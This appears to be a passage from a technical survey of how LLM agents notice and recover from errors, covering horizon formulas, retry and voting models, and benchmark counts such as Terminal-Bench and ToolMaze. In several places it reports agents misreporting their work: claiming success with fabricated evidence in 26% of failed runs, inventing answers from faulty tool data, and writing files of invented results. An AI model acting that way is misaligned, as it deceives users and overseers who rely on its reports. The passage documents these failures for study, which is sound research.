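The formula with r treats correction as instantaneous. In practice an agent may take many steps to find an error, and the run can fail in the meantime. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this delay by modeling a run as clean, contaminated (carrying an error but not yet failed) or failed.

At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability ρ, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. Wang and colleagues write r for ρ, the chance of recovery in a single step. The r in the previous formula is instead the share of errors that the agent eventually corrects. Since a contaminated run can leave its state only through recovery or failure, that share is ρ/(ρ + b).

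In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step (q = 0.03), and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing (b = 0.05). If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step (ρ = 0.25), 97% of runs are clean and 3% are contaminated after the first step. After the second, 94.8% are clean, 5.0% are contaminated and 0.15% have failed. After 100 steps, 64% of runs have not failed and 58% are clean, compared with 11% and 5% without recovery.

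Under these settings the agent eventually corrects 0.25/0.30, or 83%, of its errors. From that share, the simpler formula gives a 61% chance of finishing 100 steps, close to the 58% of runs that end clean. The delay therefore matters little when the agent resolves errors quickly compared with the length of the run, and more when recovery is slow. With ρ = 0.05, 31% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, but only 23% are clean. The other 8% would end with an error in the finished work, so the clean share is the better guide to a task horizon.

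Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in their model depends mainly on recovery, but they varied only ρ and held q and b fixed. Over a long run, the chance of failure per step is roughly qb/(ρ + b), so halving q also halves that chance. In their example, ρ would have to rise from 0.25 to 0.55 to have the same effect. The value of b also matters, and it depends partly on the environment. If errors turned into failures five times as fast, as they might where the agent can't undo its actions, a ρ of 0.25 would correct only half of them. The numbers in the example are illustrative. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a related kind of model to recorded runs of real agents, which is one way to replace them with estimates.

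All of these models use constant rates. The general form, which Wang and colleagues also give, multiplies the chances of getting past each step:

S = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

λ is the hazard, the chance of failing at a step given that the run has not failed before it. In the formula with r, the hazard is q(1 − r) at every step. It would rise during a run if errors made further errors more likely or if recovery became harder as work accumulated. *SkillHorizon* (2026) found some sign that recovery becomes harder. Its agents recovered from 84% of failed checks within three further checks in the smaller workloads, but from only 70% in the largest. If those figures held for errors in general, the gain from recovery would drop from a factor of 6.4 to 3.3, and a formula with one fixed r would overestimate the longest horizons.

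### The ceiling set by unnoticed errors

To correct an error, an agent has to notice it and then repair it. If it notices a share d of its errors and repairs a share f of those, then r = d × f. Let u = 1 − d be the share it never notices. Even perfect repair leaves r no higher than 1 − u, so

gain = 1/(1 − r) ≤ 1/u

An agent that fails to notice one error in five (u = 0.2) can multiply its horizon by at most five, from 69 steps to about 347 when q = 0.01. The horizon grows by a factor of 1.7 if the agent repairs half of the errors it notices and by 3.6 if it repairs 90% of them. For the agent that repairs 90%, halving the unnoticed share to 10% would raise the factor to 5.3, slightly more than the 5 it would get from perfect repair with the share still at 20%.

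The ceiling also limits how fast the horizon can grow. While repair improves, the horizon can grow faster than per-step accuracy alone would allow. Once the agent repairs nearly every error it notices, any further acceleration has to come from a smaller u. In a closed deduction such as the parcel problem, a wrong inference leaves no sign, so u and the gain are both close to 1 unless the model catches the mistake by redoing its work.

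This count includes only errors that would ruin the run, so a misspelled code comment doesn't lower the bound. The bound also assumes that nothing removes an unnoticed error by accident, as happens when an agent rewrites a faulty file for another reason.

### The cost of repair

Repair takes steps, and the agent can make errors in those steps too. Suppose each error costs k extra steps and every step, including the extra ones, has the error rate q. A task that needs n productive steps then takes a total of N = n + qkN, which gives

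N = n / (1 − qk)

With q = 0.01, repairs of 10 steps add 11% to the length of the run, repairs of 50 steps double it, and repairs of 90 steps multiply it by ten. If a repair takes k steps, it introduces qk new errors on average. As qk approaches 1, the average length of the run grows without limit. With q = 0.05, qk reaches 1 when repairs take 20 steps.

Wang and colleagues mention that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. In this formula, that corresponds to qk = 0.75, for instance an error rate q of 5% and repairs that take k = 15 steps. The length of a run is therefore a poor measure of how much work the task needed.

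METR's horizon measures a task by how long it takes a human, so the agent's extra recovery steps don't lengthen the task. They can still lower the horizon, because the agent may exhaust its budget and because each extra step is another chance to make an error it fails to correct. Counting only the second effect, the horizon in productive steps is (1 − qk) ln 2 / (q(1 − r)). With q = 0.01, r = 0.9 and k = 20, it is about 555 steps, compared with 693 without the extra steps. The proportional loss is qk, so it shrinks as q falls.

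An agent can also return to an earlier state and redo the work instead of repairing it. If it checks its work every m steps and discards the whole segment when the check fails, then, as Zhao and colleagues derive, the expected cost is

(n/m)(m + c)(1 − q)^(−m)

where c is the price of a check, in model calls. Checking after every step wastes money on checks, and checking only at the end wastes work. The best interval is roughly √(c/q). For the 16-step chains and a check that costs one call, the formula gives a cost of 33.6 calls with a check at every step, 24.4 with a check every four steps and 38.0 with a single check at the end. Zhao and colleagues measured 24.2 for the four-step interval with GPT-6 Astra.

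On a fresh set of 100 chains, rollback every four steps left one failure, compared with 49 on the earlier set without any check. The model's error rate was the same on both sets, so the difference comes from recovery. But the check relied on ordinary code that computed the correct result of each segment, and few agents have a check that good.

### Retrying subtasks

An agent that completes each of 20 subtasks 80% of the time completes all of them with probability 0.8^20, or 1.2%. If it can try each subtask up to three times, stopping when a perfect check confirms success, it does much better. Assuming the tries are independent, all three fail 0.8% of the time, so the agent completes the whole task with probability 0.992^20, or about 85%. In the earlier formula, r is 0.96. The agent needs only about 25 tries on average, instead of 20.

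The 85% depends on the perfect check and on the independence of the tries. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption about the 20 subtasks | Chance of completing all of them |
|---|---|
| One try each | 1.2% |
| Up to three independent tries, perfect check | 85% |
| As above, but the check accepts one wrong result in ten | 54% |
| As above with a perfect check, but the agent can never do one subtask in 20 | 33% |
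| As above with a perfect check, but after a failed try the later ones succeed 40% of the time | 22% |

In the third row, the check misses 10% of errors, and more tries hardly help. Zhao and colleagues give the share of accepted results that are wrong, with unlimited retries, as qa/(qa + 1 − q) for a check that accepts wrong results with probability a and never rejects right ones. That share is 2.4% per subtask here, which limits the success rate on the whole task to 61%. A second check would reduce the share, but only if it tends to miss different errors. Checks that wrongly reject good work do less damage, since they mostly lead to extra tries.

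In the fourth row, a single try still succeeds 80% of the time on average, but 5% of subtasks can't be solved and the others succeed 84% of the time. Even unlimited tries would raise the result only to 36%. Real tasks seem to vary in this way. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that the chance of failing any single problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many problems fell much more slowly because a few were extremely hard. The same effect appears in *ReAPO* (2026), which trains models on repeated attempts, since the problems left for later attempts are those that all earlier attempts failed to solve.

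*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compares the reported results of coding agents with what they would have been if repeated attempts were independent. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five fresh starts, against a predicted 86.7%. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, against a predicted 79.0%. The attempts shared no history, so the shortfall probably reflects tasks that the agents could hardly do at all.

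The last row of the table uses Yang's own model, in which a failed attempt stays in the agent's context and makes the next ones worse. If the first try succeeds with probability p₀ and every later one with probability p₁, the chance of success within K tries is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1))

The idea is plausible, and both models in Li and Li's proof experiments did worse when they saw their own failed proofs. But Yang's evidence for it is weak. He applies the formula to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it would be expected to solve 98.6% within three. The formula fits with p₁ = 11.3%, but he chose that value to match the 81.2%, and he could have matched any result between 76.1% and 100% equally well. Hard tasks could explain the shortfall from 98.6%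 just as well.

### Voting without a check

An agent without any check can correct errors by voting on each step, as self-consistency does on whole answers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system made no mistakes. It used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to produce each move from the current position and a written strategy, and sampled answers until one led every other by three votes.

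If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a required lead of v votes selects the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)

At one error per thousand steps, a single pass through the puzzle would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of any error in the whole run to about 0.1%, and the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Zhao and colleagues prove a related result for chains in which a mistake never shows up later. For a fixed error rate, sampling without feedback takes a number of calls that grows as n log n, where n is the number of steps, and a perfect check at every step makes it grow in proportion to n. On tasks that split into small steps with a known form, then, an agent can still be reliable without a check, but it needs more calls.

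Few tasks can be split this neatly. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and each call received only what its move required, so earlier mistakes could not accumulate in its context. Voting is also less reliable when errors coincide. In the full run, the first two answers were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which removed some of these shared errors. If a model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, extra votes make that wrong answer more likely to win.

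## How often successful runs contain corrected errors

The horizon formulas require a value for r, the share of errors that an agent corrects before they ruin the run. The few researchers who have read runs closely and marked the errors report different quantities that are easy to confuse.

### Three measures of recovery

Suppose an agent makes ten runs and succeeds in four. One success contains no errors, and the other three contain one error each, which the agent corrected. Each of the six failed runs contains an error that the agent never corrected, and in two of them it also corrected an earlier one. These runs give three different figures:

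- Of the four successful runs, three contain a corrected error (75%).
- Of the eleven errors, the agent corrected five (45%).
- Of the nine runs that contain an error, three succeeded (33%).

Only the 45% can serve as r, and only if each of the eleven errors, left uncorrected, would have made its run fail. The 75% is the share of successful runs that contain a corrected error, and the 33% is the success rate among runs that contain any error. That success rate can be low even for an agent that corrects most of its errors, because one uncorrected error is enough to make a run fail.

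Few studies count corrected errors. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, found that most evaluations concentrate on final outcomes and cover recovery unevenly. One exception is *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which examined each of 1,403 errors made by web and computer-use agents and found that the agents had corrected 725.

### Corrected errors on Terminal-Bench

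The largest count for coding agents comes from *Failure as a Process* by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026). (They are a different group from Zhao, Guo and colleagues, who ran the arithmetic chains.) The study used Terminal-Bench, a set of 240 tasks in which an agent types commands in an isolated computer environment. A test suite passes or fails each run based only on the final state.

The study covers seven models, some closed (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and some with open weights (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Instruct, Devstral 2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B). Each ran in three scaffolds (the lightweight MiniSWE, the tool-rich OpenHands and the terminal-based Terminus2). The researchers began collecting runs in May 2025 and took about 71% of them from an earlier public release, so the results describe the agents of 2025. For a fair comparison, they kept only the 89 tasks that all 21 combinations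 of model and scaffold had covered. That left 1,794 valid runs, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for each. Human annotators then checked the drafts against the complete runs and made the final decision on every label. Two people labeled each failed run independently, and they agreed closely on the causes of errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and even more closely on when the errors occurred. These figures are for failed runs, so they do not directly measure the reliability of the labels on successful ones.

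About 433 of the 610 successful runs (71%) recovered from at least one error, and the other 29% contained no observable mistake. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But 92% of successful runs responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. The 92% is presumably a share of the successful runs that had a signal, since only 74% had one.

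Zhao, Li and colleagues conclude that a visible sign of error matters less for recovery than the agent's response to it. Their comparison of successful and failed runs probably exaggerates the difference, though. A successful run never reaches a point of no return, so its agent has the whole run to respond. Half of the failed runs had passed that point by about step 12, while the first visible sign of failure came at a median of step 16. In many failed runs, the sign seems to have come too late for the agent to recover.

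Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. The researchers suggest that an agent should stop and rethink its diagnosis once a repair runs well past the usual length of a successful one. That is sensible, but failed recoveries would tend to be longer anyway, because they continue until the agent gives up or exhausts its budget. To decide whether to continue, an agent needs to know how often a repair that has already lasted ten steps still succeeds, which can't be worked out from the two medians. The study also left out 1,197 runs that timed out or otherwise ended abnormally. Long repairs are probably more likely to time out, so the median for all failed recoveries may be higher than 12 steps.

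### How the failed runs went wrong

The researchers marked three points in each failed run. The decisive error is the one that, in hindsight, determined the failure. Lock-in is the step after which the agent made no successful correction. The third point is the first observable sign that something was wrong, if any. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median lock-in at about step 12, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The gap between the two within a single run was usually smaller, with a median of one step. In 39% of failed runs there was no gap. In 239 runs, about a fifth, the agent could still have recovered more than ten steps after the error.

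In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 its command to find the repository and move into it failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 the agent had settled on the wrong directory, where it wrote every page of the site. At step 23 it tried to record its work in version control and got an error that the directory was not a repository.

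*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) suggests that recovery can stay possible for longer. It estimates the chance of success at each point of a run by continuing from that point several times. The 60 runs had a median length of 100 steps, on tasks that the agent passed between 25% and 75% of the time. The decisive step came at a median of 27% of the way through, much as on Terminal-Bench, but the point of no return came a median of 19 steps later, compared with the one-step gap reported by Zhao, Li and colleagues. Longer runs account for some of the difference. The definitions probably account for more, because a fresh continuation can succeed where the recorded one did not. Zhao, Li and colleagues note that their lock-in means only that they observed no recovery. Their gap therefore measures how soon these agents stopped recovering, and the tasks may have remained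 solvable for much longer.

On the causes of decisive errors, the study separates three broad groups:

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored, forgot or misread information it had | 57.9% | Acting on an unverified assumption (30.7%) |
| The agent lacked knowledge or skill | 32.8% | Missing knowledge of a field or tool (24.0%) |
| The environment blocked the agent | 9.4% | An external blocker (8.8%) |

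Misused information was the largest cause in all 21 combinations, with a share between 44% and 80%. In one run, a Gemini agent tried to use sudo, the program that grants administrator rights, and learned that it was not installed. The agent concluded, without testing, that it lacked permission to create the directory the task asked for, and built it somewhere else. An agent could correct errors of this kind without learning anything new.

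After lock-in, only 18% of failed runs stopped quickly. In 24%, the agent mostly repaired the wrong problem, for a median of 21 further steps, and these runs account for 39% of the steps wasted after lock-in. Another 15% mainly repeated the same approach, and 28% mainly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed a success it had not achieved and backed the claim with fabricated evidence. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, which suggests that it was a response to failure and seldom the cause. Because agents sometimes fabricate evidence, their own reports of repairs cannot be relied on to count corrections.

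An outside observer did not do much better in real time. Zhao, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 2,659 partial runs without knowing how they ended and judge whether each had already locked in. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it detected only 18.2% of the runs that had locked in, or 28.8% when it also received the task's requirements. The requirements helped most where the agent had neglected one of them, raising detection of those errors from 3% to 22%. The model flagged fewer than one failure in ten before lock-in.

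### Success without recovery

These agents succeeded in 34% of 1,794 runs. Only 29% of those successes, about 177 runs or 9.9% of the total, were free of errors. If the other 71% all depended on a correction, the agents would have succeeded in roughly 10% of runs had they never corrected anything.

The counts also give the success rate of runs that contained an error. The researchers assigned a decisive error to every failed run, so 1,184 failures and 433 successes contained one, and 27% of these 1,617 runs succeeded. The share of errors corrected is harder to obtain without a count of errors per run. It can be inferred from the constant-rate model, in which a run is free of errors with probability (1 − q)^n and succeeds with probability (1 − q(1 − r))^n. For small q, the number of steps cancels out:

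1 − r ≈ ln(0.340) / ln(0.099) ≈ 0.47

So r would be about 53%, and recovery would make the horizon about 2.1 times as long.

These figures overstate how much recovery contributes to success, because some of the corrected errors would have done no harm. For example, an agent that mistypes a file path, sees an error message and retypes the path might otherwise have found the file another way or never needed it. The researchers counted the errors that agents recovered from, but did not test what would have happened without those corrections. Such a test would require restarting each run from the faulty state and preventing that particular repair.

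Harmless errors seem to be common when agents do research on the web. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,790 runs in which agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web to answer difficult questions. Experts marked the stretches of each run where the agent made or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected its path to the answer, but not mistakes from which the agent had recovered. They marked errors in 36.9% of successful runs and 97.3% of failed ones. In one case, the agent named the correct essay although its evidence did not support the choice. The totals imply that more than 500 runs succeeded without correcting a marked error. These were about 27% of the runs with such errors, while about 96% of the runs without one succeeded.

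The table shows how the Terminal-Bench estimate changes if some of the 433 runs with a correction contained only harmless errors.

| Share of the 433 runs with only harmless errors | Success rate without recovery | Implied r | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 53% | 2.1 times |
| A quarter | 15.9% | 41% | 1.7 times |
| Half | 21.9% | 29% | 1.4 times |

Another simplification probably makes the estimate of r too low. The model treats all tasks as equally hard, but some were probably beyond these agents. If a third of the runs were hopeless, the original counts would imply an r of about 65% on the rest. Nobody has measured either proportion for these runs, so the counts are compatible with an r anywhere from about 30% to 65%, and possibly outside that range. An r near zero is hard to believe, however, because almost all of the 433 runs would have to have contained only harmless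 errors.

### What counts as an error

All of these counts depend on a judgment about which steps are errors. Programs return an exit code, a number that is zero when a command succeeds, but a nonzero code does not always mean the agent made an error. A common search tool returns a nonzero code when it finds no match, which may be the result the agent wanted. A careful programmer also writes a test that reproduces a bug before fixing it, and that test is supposed to fail. If every nonzero code counted as an error, an agent that worked this way would appear to make an error and recover from it on every task.

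In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) built training data from agent runs and wanted to discard those in which the agent kept repeating a failed action. They had a model review the doubtful cases and told it that repeated error messages do not prove repeated failure. Running the tests again after a different repair did not count, nor did testing a case that should fail or waiting for a service to start. To count as repeated failure, a run had to include at least three attempts without meaningful changes or new information.

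Corrections need a similar rule. If a test fails and the agent's next command succeeds, the agent has recovered only if that command fixed the problem the test exposed. Listing the files in a folder would also succeed, but it would not fix the problem. When the model corrects an error in its reasoning before acting, the correction leaves little trace in the commands and their results, so some of the 29% of successful runs without an observable mistake may also contain corrected errors.

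Zhao, Li and colleagues define an error as a problematic step, but in successful runs they look for recovery from "decisive errors", which they otherwise define as errors that determine the eventual failure. A successful run can't contain an error of that kind, so they evidently mean something like an error that could have become decisive. Depending on how strictly annotators applied this, the 71% could include few harmless errors or many.

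The choice of runs can determine the measured rate of corrected errors before anyone labels an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues, whose model of clean and contaminated runs appeared earlier, also had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. Something in the run flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response removed the wrong state. Because they studied only failures, and recorded for each the earliest fault whose consequences lasted to the end, they excluded any fault that the agents had corrected. The result is evidence of how these failures unfolded but cannot be used to estimate r.

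Some runs also fail without the agent making an error in the ordinary sense. In 26 of 58 runs of one system that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software produced a final answer that no agent had written. A study that assigns an error to every failure counts these runs as containing errors, which lowers the apparent success rate of runs with errors.

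### Counts from other coding agents

Earlier studies of coding agents, mostly on SWE-bench or similar sets of bugs, did not set out to count corrected errors, but some of their figures come close to such a count. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, read 120 runs by hand, 40 from each of three agents, and labeled how each thought, action and result related to the next. One error they recorded was an action that did not match the thought before it. For RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5, such mismatches occurred in 1 of 10 successful runs and 12 of 30 failed ones. This means 1 of the 13 runs with a mismatch succeeded, compared with 9 of the 27 without one.

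The same study found that agents misread results about as often in successful runs as in failed ones. RepairAgent's next thought misinterpreted the result in 4.0% of cases in successful runs and 3.3% in failed runs. At an average of 22 iterations, that is a little under one misreading per successful run. For OpenHands, the figures were 2.8% and 3.3%. Successful and failed runs differed more in how often the agent disregarded a result. In RepairAgent's successful runs, 0.9% of results had no influence on the next action, compared with 6.5% in failed runs. For OpenHands, the figures were 2.7% and 5.3%. The sample contains only about ten successes per agent, but it agrees with the signal and response rates on Terminal-Bench, where agents received about as many warnings in failed runs as in successful ones but used them less.

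Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, collected 2,614 OpenHands runs on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and compared runs with others that had passed the same task. On the 47 tasks suited to this comparison, 10.7% of passing runs were what they call Lucky Passes, which reached a correct result through a weak process such as brittle trial and error. This is much lower than 71% because it measures something different, and an agent that makes one mistake, reads the error message and fixes it would not normally be a Lucky Pass. The Lucky Pass rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models, so an average over many systems, like the 71%, could hide equally large differences.

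The closest figures for a 2026 model come from Xie and colleagues, who trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model released in February 2026, to recover from its own failed runs. They tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version of the benchmark. A model judged whether the agent recovered from each of five types of error, and people checked the judgments. Even after training, the recovery rates were 32% or lower for mistakes in planning, implementation, verification, and managing time and resources. The rate was higher only for wrongly used commands. These are rates per type of error, so they are closer to r than the 71% is. They are also lower than the 53% inferred above, which is consistent with the model's small size and with counting only substantial errors.

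### Run length and newer models

The share of successful runs with a corrected error also depends heavily on run length. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 2% per step and corrects half of its errors, and every uncorrected error is fatal. In the constant-rate model, the three measures diverge as the task gets longer, even though the agent's recovery skill stays the same.

| Steps in the task | Success rate | Successful runs with a corrected error | Errors corrected | Success rate of runs with an error |
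|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 48% |
| 50 | 61% | 40% | 50% | 38% |
| 150 | 22% | 78% | 50% | 18% |

A long run gives the agent more chances to make an error, so a long run that succeeds has probably involved a correction. A lower error rate reduces the share of successful runs that contain a corrected error. At 50 steps, cutting the error rate from 2% of steps to 1% would lower the share from 40% to 22%, although the agent would be more reliable. A high share therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent recovers well.

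In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared three agents on SWE-bench and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. Agents wandering after an error could explain this, but so could task difficulty, since harder tasks take longer and fail more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, also found that failed runs were longer for every agent they studied, by 14% to 112%. When they compared runs of the same task, however, successful runs tended to be longer, and agents that spent more of their steps checking their work were more successful. Noticing and fixing errors would produce this pattern, as would careful checking that found nothing wrong.

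The effect of length can be removed by comparing agents at the same success rate. If S is the success rate, the share of successful runs with a corrected error in the constant-rate model is

1 − S^(r/(1 − r))

The error rate and the number of steps no longer appear in the formula. On tasks at an agent's own 50% horizon, the share of successes that contain a correction would be 15% if the agent corrects 19% of its fatal errors (r = 19%), 50% if it corrects 50%, and 80% if it corrects 70%. At 90%, nearly every success would contain a correction.

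Nobody seems to have published such a count for leading 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. These models make fewer errors, which would lower the share on the tasks in the Terminal-Bench study, so a figure below 71% there would not mean that recovery had become worse. The share could easily be higher than 71% on tasks near the newer models' own horizons, which are many times longer. That would mean better recovery only if the older agents had a lower share at their own horizons.

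## What makes an error visible to the agent

For an agent to notice an error, the environment has to produce a sign that something went wrong, the sign has to reach the model, and the model has to read it correctly. The GPT-5 agent that built a website in the wrong directory had no sign at first, because its command failed without printing anything. The Gemini agent that lacked the sudo program got a clear message but took it to mean that it lacked permission. A sign can also fail to reach the model, for example when the agent never runs the tests or the scaffold cuts off long output before the line that matters.

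The losses at each step multiply. Suppose the environment produces a sign for 80% of an agent's errors, 95% of those signs reach the model, and the model reads 90% of them correctly. The agent then notices 68% of its errors, and the unnoticed ones limit its horizon to about three times its length without recovery. Even if the model read every sign correctly, the agent would notice only 76%. Better reading alone does little about silent errors, which leave no visible sign when the agent makes them.

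### How much different signs reveal

An agent working on the function that counts working days could meet any of the following signs.

| Sign | Example | What the agent learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type error | Line 14 passes text where the function needs a date | The place and nature of the fault | Whether the code does the right thing once it compiles |
| Failed test | Monday to Sunday should give 5 but gives 6 | Which behavior is wrong, and by how much | Which line causes it |
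| Missing file | There is no holiday calendar at the given path | The path leads nowhere | Whether the path is wrong or the file doesn't exist yet |
| Permission error | The server refuses access to the calendar | This request will not work | Whether there is another, permitted source |
| No message | The function returns 6, and no test covers weekends | Nothing, unless it checks the number itself | Everything |

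A precise message does not always lead to a repair. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by the action that should follow. After a temporary server failure, the agent should repeat the same call. If an edit fails because a required field is empty, the agent should fill in the field. If a server requires a credential it doesn't have, the agent should stop and tell the user. Missing files and nonzero exit codes go into a fourth, ambiguous group because the right response depends on context.

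### Correction rates by type of error

In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) counted how often agents corrected each type of error while turning Figma user interface designs into working web pages. The 96 runs came from Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language-model pipeline extracted 590 errors from the transcripts, of which the agents corrected 415 (70.3%).

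| Type of error | Errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 11 | 100% |
| Syntax | 33 | 91% |
| Preview rejected by automatic checks | 18 | 89% |
| Type | 7 | 86% |
| Software dependency | 28 | 79% |
| Git (version control) | 64 | 75% |
| Runtime | 4 | 75% |
| Failed tool call | 419 | 66% |
| Configuration | 6 | 17% |

Gupta and Chandwani conclude that the quality of the error message decides whether an agent recovers. Agents corrected over 85% of errors with compiler-style messages, but only 17% of those with ambiguous configuration signals. The first rate is fairly solid, since agents corrected 47 of 51 build, syntax and type errors. The second comes from one correction in six errors, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. The error types also differ in more than their messages. A missing bracket is easy to fix as well as to find, while a wrong setting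 may need knowledge that the agent lacks. To separate the effect of the message from that of the error type, someone would have to give agents the same error with a good message and with a poor one.

Codex corrected the largest share of its errors, 74%, compared with 71% for Claude Code and 64% for Gemini CLI, although it received only raw output. In the other two scaffolds, each preview of the page triggered automatic checks for crashes, blank pages and broken links, and the agent received a diagnosis and the next required action. However, Codex previewed its work in only 5 of 34 runs, while the other two did so in 60 of 62, so errors that only a preview would have revealed went uncounted in most Codex runs. The 70.3% is therefore the share of visible errors that the agents corrected, and an upper estimate of the share for all errors.

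### Wrong results without an error message

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how much error messages help agents by inserting faults with and without them into the same 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. The study used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a reasoning version and an ordinary one. Software between the agent and its tools inserted one fault per run. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced error messages. In the fourth type of fault, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right form, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing.

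The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message, 58.8% of runs with a wrong value but no error message, and 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked properly. If they raised unfounded doubts about the wrong values at the same 26.8% rate, they actually noticed only about 44% of them. The rates for the three faults with a message were within a point of one another, although each fault required a different response, so the message seems to matter more than the type of fault behind it.

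Agents with reasoning training flagged problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions but changed their next action more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well. Adding an instruction to check each result made no measurable difference for the two Claude models that Kraishan tested with it. Wrong values rarely affected the final state of the environment, because the agents mostly read them and repeated them in their reports. A benchmark that inspects only the final state would therefore miss most of this damage.

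Newer models have the same weakness. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks with simulated tools, and tests nine models on it, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some faults produced an error message, and others produced a wrong result in the expected format, such as a negative stock count. The table shows average recovery rates when the prompt warned the models that tools could fail and suggested ways to recover.

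| Fault | With an error message | Faulty result, no message |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears on a second try | 81% | 28% |
| Persists | 38% | 18% |

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked, but only 6% when they returned a temporary faulty result without a message. The warning raised its success rate on the faulty-tool tasks to 28%, and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 7% to 43%. The ToolMaze prompt was more specific than the line Kraishan added, which may be why it helped. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters went with 17.9 more percentage points of success on fault-free tasks, but only 4.9 more points of recovery.

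Agents that accept a faulty result may invent an answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6 to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication and 19 to 68% recovered correctly. The fabrications began when the agent first accepted the faulty data, before it had retried anything or strayed from its goal.

These studies insert faults into tools, so the agent does not make the original mistake. When an agent's own wrong action produces a plausible result, the agent may find the problem even harder to notice, because the result is often what it expected.

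A program can make some silent faults visible to the agent. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) extracted rules from fault-free runs, such as "a price is always positive", and checked each tool result against them. When a result broke a rule, the program added a notice that named the rule and listed other tools the agent could use. Across four DeepSeek and Qwen models, these notices raised the completion rate on ToolMaze tasks with silent faults from 10.9% to 28.1%. The list of tools accounted for the gain. A warning without the list did no better than no warning, and a general caution with the list worked as well as the specific diagnosis. On faults modeled on reported incidents, which the rules did not anticipate, detection fell to 46% and the completion rate did not improve.

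### How the message reaches the model

How an agent responds to a clear error message can depend on where the message appears in the conversation. Woo and colleagues tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Errors usually come back as the result of the failed tool call. In that arrangement, five of the six models in their first study repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right response. When the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error in the user's message, the same five models almost always took the right action after temporary and fixable errors.

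Replacing a failed call with a note containing the error and advice had a serious side effect in Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of errors it could not fix when the error stayed in the tool result, but after only 2% when the note replaced the call. It stopped after every such error when the failed call stayed in the conversation and the same note followed in a new user message. This last arrangement worked best on average, but most of its advantage over removing the call came from the Llama models, and one Qwen model did worse with it.

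Woo and colleagues then built the arrangement into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze faults with an error message, the success rate rose by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 for models of 32 to 70 billion. On Kraishan's tasks, the success rate didn't measurably change. In a small test with a coding agent, a server refused access to data the agent needed. With the arrangement, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in 5.

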